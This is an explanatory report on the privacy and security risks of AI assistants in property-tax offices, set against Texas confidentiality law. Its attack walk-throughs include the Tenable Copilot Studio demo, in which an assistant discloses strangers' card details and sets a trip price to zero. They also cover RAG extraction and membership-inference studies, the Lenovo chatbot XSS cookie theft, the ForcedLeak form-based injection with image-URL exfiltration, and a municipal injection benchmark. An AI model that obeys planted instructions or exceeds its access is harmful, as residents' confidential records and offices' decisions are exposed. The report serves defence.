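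The age rule does not mention disability. The record also lists an exemption for disabled owners as a kind of partial exemption, and that section does not prohibit posting it online. An office may still want its assistant to leave the exemption out.

### What the office must keep to itself

Identity numbers are the most obvious thing to steal. Texans who apply for an exemption give a driver's licence, identity card or Social Security number. The Senate Research Center's *H.B. 500* (2003) noted that these numbers were open to the public, and Texas made them confidential that year. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2068* (2025) extended that protection, from September 2025, to the name, age, home address and telephone number of any child mentioned in an application. An office that removed confidential details from its scanned applications for an assistant in 2024 would have to go through them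 again to remove the children's details.

The protection covers only those details, not the whole application. A doctor's letter supporting a disability exemption isn't on the list, although other privacy law may well protect it. By contrast, an application for agricultural designation, which can lower the tax on farmland, is confidential in full, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Tax Code Section 23.45*. A filter that removed identity numbers and children's details would take out what the exemption rule protects, but leave most of a farmer's confidential application readable.

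Some of the most sensitive records are renditions, the statements businesses file each year to declare the equipment and stock they use to earn income. A rendition lists what the business holds, where it keeps it and, in most cases, what it is worth, which would interest a competitor or a thief. Section 22.27 of the Texas *Tax Code* makes renditions confidential, along with income and expense figures for a property and any sale prices given to the appraisal office after a promise of confidentiality.

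The same section covers "other information the owner of property provides" in connection with an appraisal. Read literally, that might include what someone types into an appraisal district's chatbot. A homeowner preparing an appeal could well mention a cracked foundation, a pending divorce, or the valuation she would settle for. Knowing that valuation would help the district, which is on the other side of the appeal. The Dallas researchers planned to analyse their chat transcripts, and an ethics board had reviewed their study. A district with its own appeal assistant should decide before launch whether the staff who argue against appeals can read the conversations.

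Leaking protected home addresses could do the most harm. The Texas Legislature lists 37 groups of people who can have their home address kept out of the public records, including police officers, judges, child-protection caseworkers, elected officials, and victims of family violence or stalking. Most have to request this protection, and Travis CAD, the appraisal district for the county that includes Austin, directs them to a state form. Shelters for victims of family violence are protected automatically.

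The property can stay in the public record as long as the record does not name the protected person. The law hides the link between a name and an address, and an assistant can reveal that link by accident. Suppose a woman files the form and the website drops her name the same week, but the assistant searches an older copy of the records. Her former husband can then get her address by asking the assistant. A refusal can also reveal information about her. If the assistant replies that this owner's details are confidential, he learns that she owns property in the county. The assistant should give the same reply for a protected owner as for a name that isn't in the records.

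Texas makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly disclose confidential appraisal or exemption information (the wording for exemption applications is in Public.Law's *Tex. Tax Code Section 11.48*). An official whose chatbot is tricked into leaking a file has probably not disclosed it knowingly, so the threat of prosecution gives an office little reason to test its chatbot.

Other states draw these lines differently, so a county elsewhere would have to sort its records under its own state's law before deciding what its assistant may read.

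### Neighbours' records in an appeal

An owner who argues that her valuation is too high has to compare her house with other people's, so an appeal assistant would be nearly useless if it followed the usual advice to let each person see only their own records. The Dallas site gave households comparison reports to help them make this comparison.

To argue an appeal, the assistant needs only the address, size and valuation of each comparable house. The office can therefore delete the owner's name, mailing address and exemptions before giving the assistant the data. An attacker who takes over the conversation would then get a list of houses and values without the owners' details.

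Sale prices are a harder case because they are the best evidence in many appeals, but Texas does not always make them public. Owners give some prices in confidence, and appraisal districts get others from private companies. Counsel Stack's *Texas § 552.149* lists the prices from private companies as an exception to the state's public-records rules. A district might use such prices to set valuations. If it connected its assistant to the same database, a homeowner who asked why her valuation had gone up by $40,000 might receive an accurate, helpful answer that quoted a price the district had promised not to reveal.

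Access can also depend on who is asking and when. The Texas Attorney General quotes a section of the Tax Code that entitles a property's owner, or the owner's agent, to inspect its records and the supporting data once the chief appraiser has sent the records to the board that hears appeals. So the same page may be closed to everyone in April but open to the owner and her agent in June. Ordinary software should make this check, as the next section explains for customer records.

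### Public records in bulk

Public records that are harmless individually can do harm when combined, a problem privacy lawyers and engineers call aggregation. A list of every house a named person owns, or of every expensive house whose owner has an out-of-state mailing address, is more useful to a stalker or burglar than the value of the house next door.

An assistant can make such lists easier to get. The underlying file may be large and awkward, but someone who can't write a database query can still type a question in English. An assistant that searches by owner's name adds only a little convenience if the office's website already does the same. If the website searches only by address, the assistant provides a search that the office left out, perhaps deliberately.

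Texas law requires large counties to post the records, but that provision does not require a search by name. A district can therefore comply with it and still give its assistant a lookup tool that takes one address and returns one property. No prompt can turn that tool into a search by name. A cap on lookups per visitor would slow down anyone copying the records one address at a time.

These limits mostly stop angry or curious people with little technical skill, a description that may fit many of those who look up a former partner. A determined data broker can still download the posted records and search them offline.

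Bulk search can expose owners whom the law protects. If a district hides a protected owner by leaving the name blank, a list of houses with blank names will largely show the homes of police officers, judges and victims of violence. An office that lets its assistant filter records should test what it returns when somebody asks for records with no owner name.

A fraudster could also copy the Dallas experiment. The researchers picked homeowners who could legally cut their taxes by appealing, mailed them a card from an organisation they had probably never heard of, and got 645 usable visitors to a personalised site. A criminal could take names, addresses and valuations from the public records and send a card offering a refund. His website could have its own chatbot, which would ask for a Social Security number. He would not need prompt injection, because he would have written the system prompt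 himself. The real office can print its website address on every tax bill, with a notice that its assistant never asks for identity numbers.

### Alameda County's rules and forms

Alameda County, California, chose an assistant that holds almost no data worth stealing. It searches the state's handbook for assessors, the tax code and official letters to assessors. Cal Poly DxHub, a centre at California Polytechnic State University that works with Amazon Web Services, built it for the county assessor's office, largely with student developers. The assistant uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and the county was piloting it internally when DxHub described it. Los Angeles County had built a chatbot to answer common questions to its assessor by 2023, according to *Assessor's Chatbot* (2023), an awards entry published by the National Association of Counties.

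Each answer from the Alameda assistant links to the source document and page. This helps against any wrong answer, because a homeowner or staff member can check the rule. An attacker who controlled the model could make it cite a page that doesn't support the answer, so the link only protects people who follow it.

The assistant also helps people find the right exemption form. It asks yes-or-no questions, which the software generates from the regulations, and then recommends a form. Here an accidental error in the questions is more likely than an attack, and it could send an eligible person to the wrong form or to none. Staff could test for this by answering the questions as invented residents whose entitlements they already know.

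DxHub has also published the assistant's code and an installation kit for other California assessors. That should give small counties a better design than they could build alone. But a flaw in the kit would reach every county that used it, as happened with the chatbot plugins.

The table compares what an attacker with full control of the model would get from four designs if the operator had added no other limits. The last two designs are hypothetical.

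| What the assistant reads | Records an attacker could obtain | Answers he could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and forms, as in Alameda County | None | What the rules are and which form to use |
| One property's record and comparable homes, probably as in Dallas County | Mostly public valuations, with owners' names if nobody removed them | Whether to appeal, by when and with what evidence |
| All the public valuation records | Lists of properties by owner, value or exemption | Who owns a property and what it is worth |
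| The office's full files | Identity numbers, business returns, confidential sale prices and protected addresses | Anything above, with private details to make a lie convincing |

The distorted answers would reach other people only through planted text.

All four assistants could have the same instruction to discuss only property tax. The Alameda assistant, like GOV.UK Chat, can't reveal a stranger's file because it has never had access to one.

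An office can lose that advantage just by letting the assistant fill in forms, which residents will ask it to do once they learn which form they need. In Texas, they would have to type a driver's licence or Social Security number into the chat, which puts the number in the model's context and probably in the log for months. If the assistant only names the form and links to it, the number goes to the office's filing system, which already has to keep it confidential.

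## A booking assistant with customer records: reading other people's data

An assistant that can open individual records needs a check on whose records each person may see. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking assistant that relied on an instruction to the model for this check. Researchers at the security company built the assistant as a demonstration, gave it invented customers and card details, and then manipulated it.

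They used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build assistants without writing code and connect them to the organisation's files and email. A clerk in a tax office could use it to build an account assistant without asking a developer.

### Three strangers' bookings and a free holiday

The researchers kept the invented customers' records in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. The assistant could create a booking there, fetch one by its number, or update one. It also had a price list for extras such as a spa day. KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, which reproduces Tenable's press release, adds that the assistant had strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

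At first the assistant would not say what tools it had. When the researchers reworded the question to look like part of the operator's instructions, it listed every action with a description. The list showed them that the assistant could change records as well as read them.

Next they asked for several bookings at once. They had given the assistant the action that fetches one item instead of the one that fetches many, expecting this to limit each customer to a single booking. The model called the action once per booking number and returned the card details for bookings 23, 24 and 25 in a single reply. Finally, they told the assistant to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. It did so because its permission to change travel dates also covered the price.

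Tenable doesn't explain why the identity rule failed, but its account suggests that the model had nothing to verify an identity with. The account mentions no sign-in and no code sent to the customer's phone, and the fetch action needed only a booking number. The model could question the person and judge the answers, or skip that step, and SharePoint would return the record either way. Booking numbers also seem to have run in sequence, so a customer who knew their own could guess other people's.

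The press release calls this a jailbreak that coerced the assistant into bypassing identity verification, but the researchers' post says that getting the extra bookings took "no tricks, no hacks". If the post is right, the disclosure is more worrying for an office, because a request for three bookings by number contains nothing an injection filter would detect. A customer who mistyped a booking number might have received a stranger's card details.

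The demonstration has the usual weaknesses. The company chose how insecure to make its target, doesn't name the model or say how many attempts failed, and sells a product for securing such assistants. A careful travel company would also leave card numbers with its payment processor. But the underlying mistake is common enough that Microsoft's (2026) list of ten misconfigurations it sees in customers' assistants includes similar ones, such as letting anyone with the link use an assistant without signing in.

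### An assistant with more access than its user

The travel assistant is a clear example of what David C calls a confused deputy. It needed access to every booking because it served every customer, but each customer was entitled to see only one. SharePoint received all its requests from the assistant and could not identify the customer behind each one. The model alone therefore decided who could see what, based on a conversation that the attacker was helping to write.

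Tax offices accept a similar risk with counter clerks, who have access to every file and only a conversation to go on, but *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why software is different. Access rules for people assume that most of them act in good faith, that audits and punishment deter the rest, and that nobody works very fast. Software acts at machine speed and isn't deterred by the threat of losing a job. A clerk would also probably notice that something was wrong when reading out 400 files to one caller.

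In Copilot Studio, the assistant's extra access often comes from the person who built it. An employee can connect a tool using their own account, and according to Microsoft, every user of the assistant then inherits that employee's permissions. People do this because it is convenient during testing, and some tools do it by default. If a senior assessor built the assistant this way, an anonymous visitor would be able to look up records with the assessor's permissions.

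Administrators can turn this option off. According to Microsoft's documentation, each user must then sign in, and the tool runs with that user's own permissions. But anything the assistant does without a user present stops working. For example, an overnight job that looks up who is about to miss a due date would fail until the office found another way to run it.

The setting also suits employees better than the public, because employees already have accounts with different permissions. Residents usually have no account in the county's database, and if the office gave all of them permission to read the whole table of tax accounts, making them sign in would not limit which records they could read. For residents, the software in front of the database has to check whether the person asking is allowed to see each record.

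Old assistants need the same attention. Microsoft also lists assistants that nobody has used for weeks and those whose owner has left the organisation. Both may still answer anyone who finds them, using whatever access they had when staff last checked them.

### The same injection against two tax assistants

Suppose a resident who owns parcel 1041 wants to know whether her neighbour at 1042 is behind on his taxes. State law determines which account details are confidential, but assume that his arrears and payment plan are. She signs in to the tax office's assistant and writes a message that gets the model to treat her as a staff member checking accounts. Assume the injection works perfectly, so the model does whatever she asks for the rest of the conversation.

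In the first design, the lookup tool accepts any parcel number. The model calls it with 1042, and the server, which uses one account with access to every record, returns the neighbour's balance, arrears and payment plan. She can then ask for 1043 and each parcel after it, or write a short program to do this.

The operator has probably told the model to look up only the user's own parcel, but attackers can retry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past that instruction, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

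In the second design, the sign-in system sends her identity to the server, which stores it where the model can't change it. The office has already linked her account to parcel 1041. When the model requests 1042, the server finds that it isn't linked to her account and returns an error. The injection works on the model as well as before, but the server's check doesn't use the conversation, so rewording or repeating the prompt doesn't help her.

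The refusals can also help detect attacks. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. A resident's account that requests 30 parcels she doesn't own will stand out in the second design, but in the first, all 30 lookups succeed and look like ordinary business.

The second design is unsafe if the model supplies the resident's identity in its request to the server, because an attacker then only has to get the model to supply someone else's. It is also unsafe if the proof of identity exists only in the conversation, where a visitor may be able to forge it, as with some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested.

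| What the attacker wants | Lookup accepts any parcel number | Server ties lookup to the signed-in resident |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's arrears | Obtained in one request | Refused |
| Every account on the street | Obtained one by one until somebody notices | Refused, with a failed request recorded each time |
| Hidden notes on her own account | Obtained if the tool returns them | Obtained if the tool returns them |
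| A lower balance on her own bill | Obtained if a tool can edit that field | Obtained if a tool can edit that field |
| The account of someone whose password she has | Obtained without the password | Obtained |

### What the server check leaves open

The third and fourth rows of the table are the same in both designs because the record is her own. If the lookup returns the whole record, it may include a note that staff suspect her of claiming an exemption she isn't entitled to. Instructing the model not to mention the note will fail sooner or later, so the server should remove such fields before the model sees the record.

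The free holiday belongs in the fourth row. A check that the booking belonged to the customer would have stopped the researchers reading bookings 23 to 25, but a customer could still have set the price of her own trip to zero. Tenable recommends limiting each write permission to particular fields, even if the organisation has to split up its data. At a tax office, a tool for changing a mailing address should accept an address and be unable to change the balance, the valuation or an exemption.

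The last row shows that the server check works only if each account is linked to the right parcel. If residents register by giving a parcel number and the owner's name, anyone can find both on the Dallas County appraisal district's website and claim a neighbour's parcel. Mailing a code to the address on the tax bill is harder to cheat. The link also has to end when the house is sold, or the previous owner will be able to see whether the new one is paying. Separated couples are harder to handle because they may still own the house jointly, and one of them may have moved to an address that the other should not learn. The office has to decide what each of them can see before the software can enforce it.

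Permitted actions can also cause harm when repeated. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is allowed. A tax assistant that can post a paper copy of a bill has the same problem if someone requests 500 copies. Du and colleagues' system limits both single actions and totals, and ordinary software blocks or holds any action that exceeds a limit. The system cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of their four sets of tests, and to 1.4% or less on the other three.

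Those figures concern instructions planted in pages and files. The system trusts the user's request and uses a language model to work out some of the limits from it. A tax office can't trust the request when the user may be the attacker, so it would have to set the limits itself. That is easy enough for an assistant with three or four tools. For example, a limit of one paper bill a day would inconvenience very few people.

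A resident can also be the victim in her own session. If the assistant reads a stranger's text while she is signed in, it can follow instructions planted there using her permissions, and the server will accept the requests because they do come from her account. The next section covers text from third parties.

### Getting stored files out through the chat

The server check covers lookups made with a tool. An assistant may also receive personal information through its document store, which is usually searched without checking whom a passage concerns. Suppose a tax office adds old hardship applications and appeal letters to the store so that the assistant can answer as experienced staff would. When a resident asks what counts as financial hardship, the search may return another resident's letter about losing his job. The model then has that letter in its context, and only its instructions discourage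 it from repeating the contents.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, break such attacks into two parts that the attacker sends as one message. The first steers the search towards the passages the attacker wants, and the second tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found. The document collections they test include medical conversations and company emails, which are closer to a tax office's casework than is the published guidance in most government assistants.

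One message recovers only a few passages, so attackers repeat the process. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) automates this by taking each recovered passage, changing its words until its meaning is unlike any earlier query, and sending the result as the next query. This pushes the search into parts of the store the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker doesn't need to know the store's size, its subject or the model behind the chatbot. With a fixed number of queries, the method recovered up to 96.9% of a store. Against systems that filtered both questions and answers, it recovered between 50.7% and 96.3%.

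Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), however, write in *ALDEN* that existing attacks of this kind typically recover little and have limited practical effect. They were introducing a stronger attack, which gave them a reason to describe earlier ones as weak, and Coşğun and colleagues report the highest figure they achieved, so an office probably can't predict its own loss from either paper. The attacks also depend on how the office stores its text, as Qi and colleagues found.

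A larger store takes more questions to copy. If the software retrieves five passages per question, an attacker needs at least 2,000 questions to copy a store of 10,000 passages, which would take more than two months at 30 questions a day. A store of 300 hardship letters, each short enough to be one passage, could be copied in as few as 60 questions. Most people with a grudge want only one letter, which could take even fewer.

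Keeping the assistant to one subject may even help the attacker here. Lyu and colleagues improve their attack by estimating which topics the data store covers and asking about those. The topics in a property-tax office's data store are easy to guess, and questions about them are all on the permitted subject.

Qi and colleagues test four defences. One has a second model reject questions that look like attempts at extraction. Another discards retrieved passages that aren't close enough in meaning to the question, which catches queries made of odd text but can also remove passages useful to honest users. The other two instruct the model either to withhold private details or to summarise instead of quoting. But a summary of a hardship letter still reveals that the man lost his job. Coşğun and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that uses only natural-sounding questions and collects the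 information in the answers, without trying to get the original wording.

### Learning that a file exists

An attacker may not need to read a file if its presence alone reveals something private. If the store's only files about individuals are hardship applications, anyone with a file has told the office that they can't afford their tax. A house buyer who learned this about the seller would know to offer less. Likewise, if the store holds medical letters supporting disability claims, anyone with a letter there has made a claim. A file's presence reveals nothing if the store covers every property in the county.

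Sometimes an attacker can find out whether the office has received a particular person's application just by asking. If the assistant has instructions not to answer that, the attacker can use membership inference, which means working out from a system's answers whether its data include a particular document. Researchers first developed the method to find out what a model had been trained on. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that it also works on document stores, because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently about something it holds. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that the attack works through the chat alone, even if the system never discloses any stored text.

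Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, test whether a chatbot's document store contains a document they already have a copy of. A program writes five broad questions that the document would answer and sends them to the chatbot. It then splits each reply into claims and uses a language model to check which ones follow from the document. Many claims should match the document's details if it is in the store; otherwise, the chatbot is more likely to give vague answers or say that it doesn't know. The program adds up the evidence and compares the total with a threshold.

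They report their results as AUC, the probability that a document in the store gets a higher score than one outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached up to 0.991 with five questions, compared with 0.915 for an earlier method that needed about 30. GPT-4, acting as a filter, caught about 6% of their questions. A specialised detector caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88% of harmless ones.

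These results may not carry over to a tax office's files. The test stores held scientific and medical literature, in which each document has distinctive content. Hardship applications share a form and much of their wording, so fewer details would distinguish one from another. The attacker must also already have the document. A former spouse or an accountant might have a copy of the application, but a curious neighbour would have to fill in a blank form with guesses, and the paper doesn't test how well the method works with a guessed document.

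Accuracy also depends on how many people the attacker tests. Suppose the method correctly flags 95% of the people in the store and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.99 allows. In a county of 100,000 owners, 500 of whom have applied for hardship relief, testing everyone would flag 475 applicants and 4,975 other people, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. But if the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person had applied, a positive result would raise that to 95%. The method is therefore good for confirming a suspicion about someone the attacker knows, but poor for compiling lists of applicants.

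Some researchers propose adding random noise to a chatbot's answers to hide the data it holds. Nguyen and colleagues found that their attack still worked against this kind of noise, and a tax office can hardly add noise to due dates, which must be exact.

It is safest to keep individual files out of the store. If the office needs the lessons from past cases, staff can write a general page on what evidence of hardship it accepts. If residents want to ask about their own applications, the office can apply the second design to the search. The software labels each passage as public or as belonging to an account, and searches only the public passages and those of the signed-in resident. A membership attack on someone else's file would then get the same answers whether or not the file existed.

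The software has to apply the labels before it ranks the passages. If it picked the five closest passages first and then removed those belonging to other people, a resident who asked about hardship might be left with one passage or none and get a poor answer. An attacker could also notice that answers on some topics were unusually thin and conclude that the system held private files on those topics.

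### Replies that run as code

An assistant can put records at risk even if it can't access any. In August 2025, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, ran on GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that one message of about 400 characters was enough to use Lena in an attack on Lenovo's own support staff. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) covered the findings the same month.

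The message opened with an ordinary question about a laptop and asked for the answer as web code. The reply included code that made any browser displaying it send its session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser to keep someone signed in from page to page. Anyone who copies it can usually pose as that person until the session ends.

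Lenovo's system stored the reply in the conversation history without removing the code. The attacker could then ask to speak to a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser also ran the code and sent off the agent's cookie. The researchers warned that an attacker could use that cookie to enter the support system as the agent and read other customers' chats, possibly including old ones. They don't claim to have done so. They thought it might also be possible to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but they did not try. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had taken corrective action.

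Wright's subscription card worked the same way, except that here a chatbot wrote the code. Donald had found a version of the problem in Eurostar's chat window, where the code ran only in his own browser. The problem is much more serious when a conversation is handed to a member of staff.

Many tax offices will want that hand-over, since disputes need a person. The staff member's screen probably has a lookup that accepts any parcel number, which staff need because they deal with every parcel. The server check described above doesn't help, because the requests come from a genuine staff session. Limiting the chatbot to certain subjects wouldn't have helped Lenovo either, since the question was about a Lenovo laptop.

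The long-established, reliable fix is for the software to treat every reply as untrusted and either display it as plain text or remove all but a few harmless kinds of formatting before storing or showing it. Cybernews also recommends a browser setting that restricts where a page may load images and code from. Websites can mark a session cookie so that code on the page can't read it, although code running in the agent's browser could still click buttons on the agent's behalf. These protections matter at least as much on the staff screen as on the public one, and an office that bought the two from different suppliers should test both.

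### Thefts from government assistants

None of the government cases described earlier involved stealing personal records through a public assistant. Even the intruders in Mexico attacked the agencies' networks directly. The customers in Tenable's test were invented, Lenovo is a private company, and the studies of document stores used the researchers' own test systems. The closest real case is the reported hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant.

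This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If an assistant's lookup accepts any parcel number, a theft would appear in the logs as valid requests and valid answers, and nothing would prompt anyone to look more closely. The victims would not know either, because laws that require an office to tell people about a breach generally apply only after the office has discovered it.

An office that wants to detect attempts to read other people's records should log three things for each lookup: the signed-in account, the parcel the model requested, and whether the server allowed the request. Staff could then search, without reading anyone's conversation, for accounts that requested other people's parcels.

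## Forms, documents and web pages: instructions planted by third parties

In 2025 Noma Security, an Israeli company, demonstrated an attack on Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Just by filling in a form on the company's public website, a stranger could instruct an employee's assistant to open the wrong records. A log of lookups would show nothing unusual, because the employee's own assistant would have made them.

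### ForcedLeak, step by step

The Web-to-Lead form saves whatever a visitor types as a lead, a record of a possible customer, in the company's database. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how the researchers compared the form's fields and chose the description field because it accepts enough text to hold multi-step instructions.

They then posed as an employee and asked Agentforce, in an ordinary business request, to deal with the new lead. Agentforce read the description and carried out both the employee's request and the planted one. It searched the database for details of leads and put them in the web address of an image in its reply, which sent them to a server the researchers controlled.

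Salesforce restricted the addresses that such an image could come from, but one address on its trusted list had expired and was on sale for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce would still trust that address under a new owner.

The researchers wrote both the planted text and the employee's question, which made the attack easier than a real one, where the attacker would have to guess the question. Noma lists predictable questions as one cause of the flaw. A tax office's questions may be more predictable than a sales team's, since staff handle thousands of similar appeals and the software may offer a button for requesting a summary.

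Noma also found that Agentforce would answer general-knowledge questions unrelated to its work, which the researchers took as a sign of weak limits. A rule limiting the agent to work topics would have stopped those answers but probably not the attack, because the planted text concerned sales leads, which the agent was meant to handle.

Noma reported the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, and from 8 September it stopped Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. It also recovered the expired address. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". That is fair, because the fix blocks one route for sending out stolen data but doesn't stop the agent from following planted instructions.

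More such flaws would follow in other popular agents, Itay Ravia told The Hacker News. He heads Aim Labs, which had earlier found a similar flaw in a Microsoft product. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed one in Agentforce and another in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The Agentforce attack again began in a public lead form, but this time the data left by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The Copilot attack used a SharePoint form and also emailed customer data to the attacker. Both companies have patched the flaws. Capsule's findings were demonstrations, although the title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents,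 suggests real thefts.

### The same steps in a tax appeal

Strangers fill in appeals and exemption applications, and employees process them. An appraiser might have an AI assistant that can read an appeal and search the office's records.

| Step | ForcedLeak | A property-tax appeal | What could break the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the text | Description field of a sales form | The box for reasons, or an attached letter | Little, because the office has to accept free text |
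| Getting a model to read it | Employee asks about the new lead | Appraiser asks for a summary | Giving the assistant only the form's fixed fields |
| Getting the model to obey | Agent carries out both requests | Assistant does the same | A more resistant model or a filter, some of the time |
| Finding private data | Agent searches the leads | Assistant opens other owners' files | Software that lets the assistant open only the case under review |
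| Sending the data out | Address of an image | An image, a link or an email | Software that blocks images and links and fixes the recipients of emails |

As with a hijacked staff session, the permission check from the booking assistant doesn't help with the fourth step. The assistant's access has to be limited to the current task. If she has opened it on parcel 1041, it could read only that file and the public details of comparable houses until she closes the case.

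Most people who appeal want a lower valuation rather than a stranger's file, so the attack can end at the third step, with a summary that makes their case look stronger than it is. No data leaves the office, so the controls that Salesforce added would have no effect.

### Appraisal offices that use AI on applications

The risk depends on whether offices let models read what owners send. TrueRoll (2026), which sells software to assessment offices, says in a press release that its AI processes tens of thousands of paper homestead exemption applications for several appraisal districts, including those of Harris, Dallas and Tarrant counties in Texas. The exemption reduces the tax on an owner's main home. The software reads poor handwriting, matches names to identity photographs and checks the results against each office's rules.

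These are a vendor's claims, and "AI" can mean many things. The release mentions large language models only in its account of property transfers, which TrueRoll worked on with Tarrant's district and McHenry County, Illinois. There, the software sorts documents, extracts the main facts, flags complicated cases for expert staff, and enters results in the office's valuation database "with minimal manual intervention". If that is accurate, routine files might go through without an official looking at them, and only the software could catch a planted sentence. The company says its system identifies possible fraud but doesn't mention planted instructions.

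*AI Can Now Automatically Process 1000s of Paper Homestead Applications*, a conference session by Masterson, the company's chief executive, describes bringing paper forms, online portals and mobile apps into a single process. This is convenient for staff, but a weakness in the shared process could affect every way of applying.

Other offices use AI more cautiously. Marin County, California, ran a pilot that reviewed land deeds for tax errors. It cost $40 and was around 99% accurate, according to officials quoted in Government Technology's *Marin County Turns to AI to ID Property Tax Errors*. Outsiders write deeds too, but the pilot flagged parcels for experts to review.

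Spain has clearer examples from outside property tax. Red.es, a public company that runs digital programmes, uses generative AI to summarise the technical reports supporting grant claims, and an official validates the summaries. The Balearic Islands government has invited bids for a network of AI agents to help staff manage case files. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) cite both as reasons to test how such systems handle hostile applicants. The study appeared in *Street Art & Urban Creativity*, which is not a security journal.

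### Three thousand attacks on municipal aid files

The researchers, from the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, built an assistant for three real aid schemes run by a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young people, a grant to help small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. The assistant reads the application form and attachments, then gives the official a summary, the main data, a suggested department to handle the file, and a checklist with a proposal on eligibility, which the official uses to make the decision. The municipality never used the assistant on real cases, and no officials took part in the test.

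The attacker is an applicant who doesn't qualify. He answers the form truthfully and plants the text elsewhere in his file, for example in an attached letter. The tests, run on 6 August 2026, covered every combination of six aims, five places for the text, five styles of wording, five levels of defence and four models, for a total of 3,000 attacks. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small, all smaller models that an office might choose to save money.

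One defence, called datamarking, inserts markers throughout the applicant's text so the model can recognise it as data. Another puts that text in a labelled block and tells the model that its instructions outrank anything inside. The researchers also tried a simple filter that looks for planted commands before the model reads the file, and then combined all three. The table gives success rates in per cent, and each figure in the first six rows is based on 100 attacks.

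| Attacker's aim | No defence | Datamarking | Labelled block | Filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Reveal the office's internal rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Get a proposal to approve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
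| All aims | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Honest files with no errors | 80.5 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 59.0 |

With all three defences in place, 14 of 600 attack attempts succeeded, and 12 of those produced false summaries or wrongly marked requirements as met. Cisneros-González and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kind of text involved. A filter can catch an order to archive the file as a duplicate because it looks out of place in a housing application, but a letter that states a lower income than the form looks like any other letter. The defences don't check whether a figure in the summary came from the official form or from the attachment.

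They rightly present this as a hypothesis, because it rests mainly on the summaries, where few attacks succeeded and the language model that scored the results tended to count too many successes. The row for requirements is just as flat, but the scoring model agreed less well with human judges there. Still, both rows matter most to an exemption applicant, who wants the official to believe he qualifies.

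A tax office can close part of this gap without a better model. If an exemption depends on income, ordinary software can copy the declared income from the form into the summary and check any figure the model writes against it. The researchers suggest similar checks but haven't tested them. The checks would not catch a false figure that appears only in a letter, or a lie on the form itself, which is a problem that predates chatbots.

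The most direct attack, a request to recommend approval, almost never worked, perhaps because the assistant had to assess each criterion separately, so a bare order to approve contradicted its checklist.

The study also scores the aims by potential harm, giving false payment details and leaked internal rules the maximum of 4 and misrouting a 1. The researchers conclude that frequency and harm are "decoupled", but this largely follows from the scoring rules, which assign those scores to any false payment detail or misrouted file. It is also unclear what an applicant gains by changing the payment details on his own claim, since he would have received the money anyway. The danger is greater when one person's document ends up in another person's file, such as a landlord's letter in a tenant's application. A refund of overpaid property tax would carry the same risk if a letter from someone else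 could change the account.

Success also depended on where the attacker put the text. Instructions worked 12.5% of the time in free-text fields and 11.5% in the body of an attachment, but only 4.7% in hidden text and metadata. The last figure may understate the risk from tricks like the white text in the Connecticut court filings, because the researchers didn't process real PDF files. They gave the model each attachment as a structured record that listed hidden text separately, which may have made the attack easier to spot. Software that extracts text from a real PDF may mix white text with the rest.

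The bottom row of the table shows the share of honest files in which the assistant made at least one error, which was about one in five even without the defences. Suppose an office receives 1,000 files, ten of which contain attacks. Using all three defences instead of none would prevent one or two successful attacks, but would raise the number of honest files with an error from about 190 to about 400. The filter alone would prevent about one successful attack with no measurable increase in errors, although the test files may have contained little text that a filter could mistake for an order.

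The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% on the most resistant of the four models to 15.1% on the least resistant, but the study doesn't report which model had which rate. The attacks were a fixed set, not adapted to the defences. Attackers who can see what fails and try again usually succeed more often.

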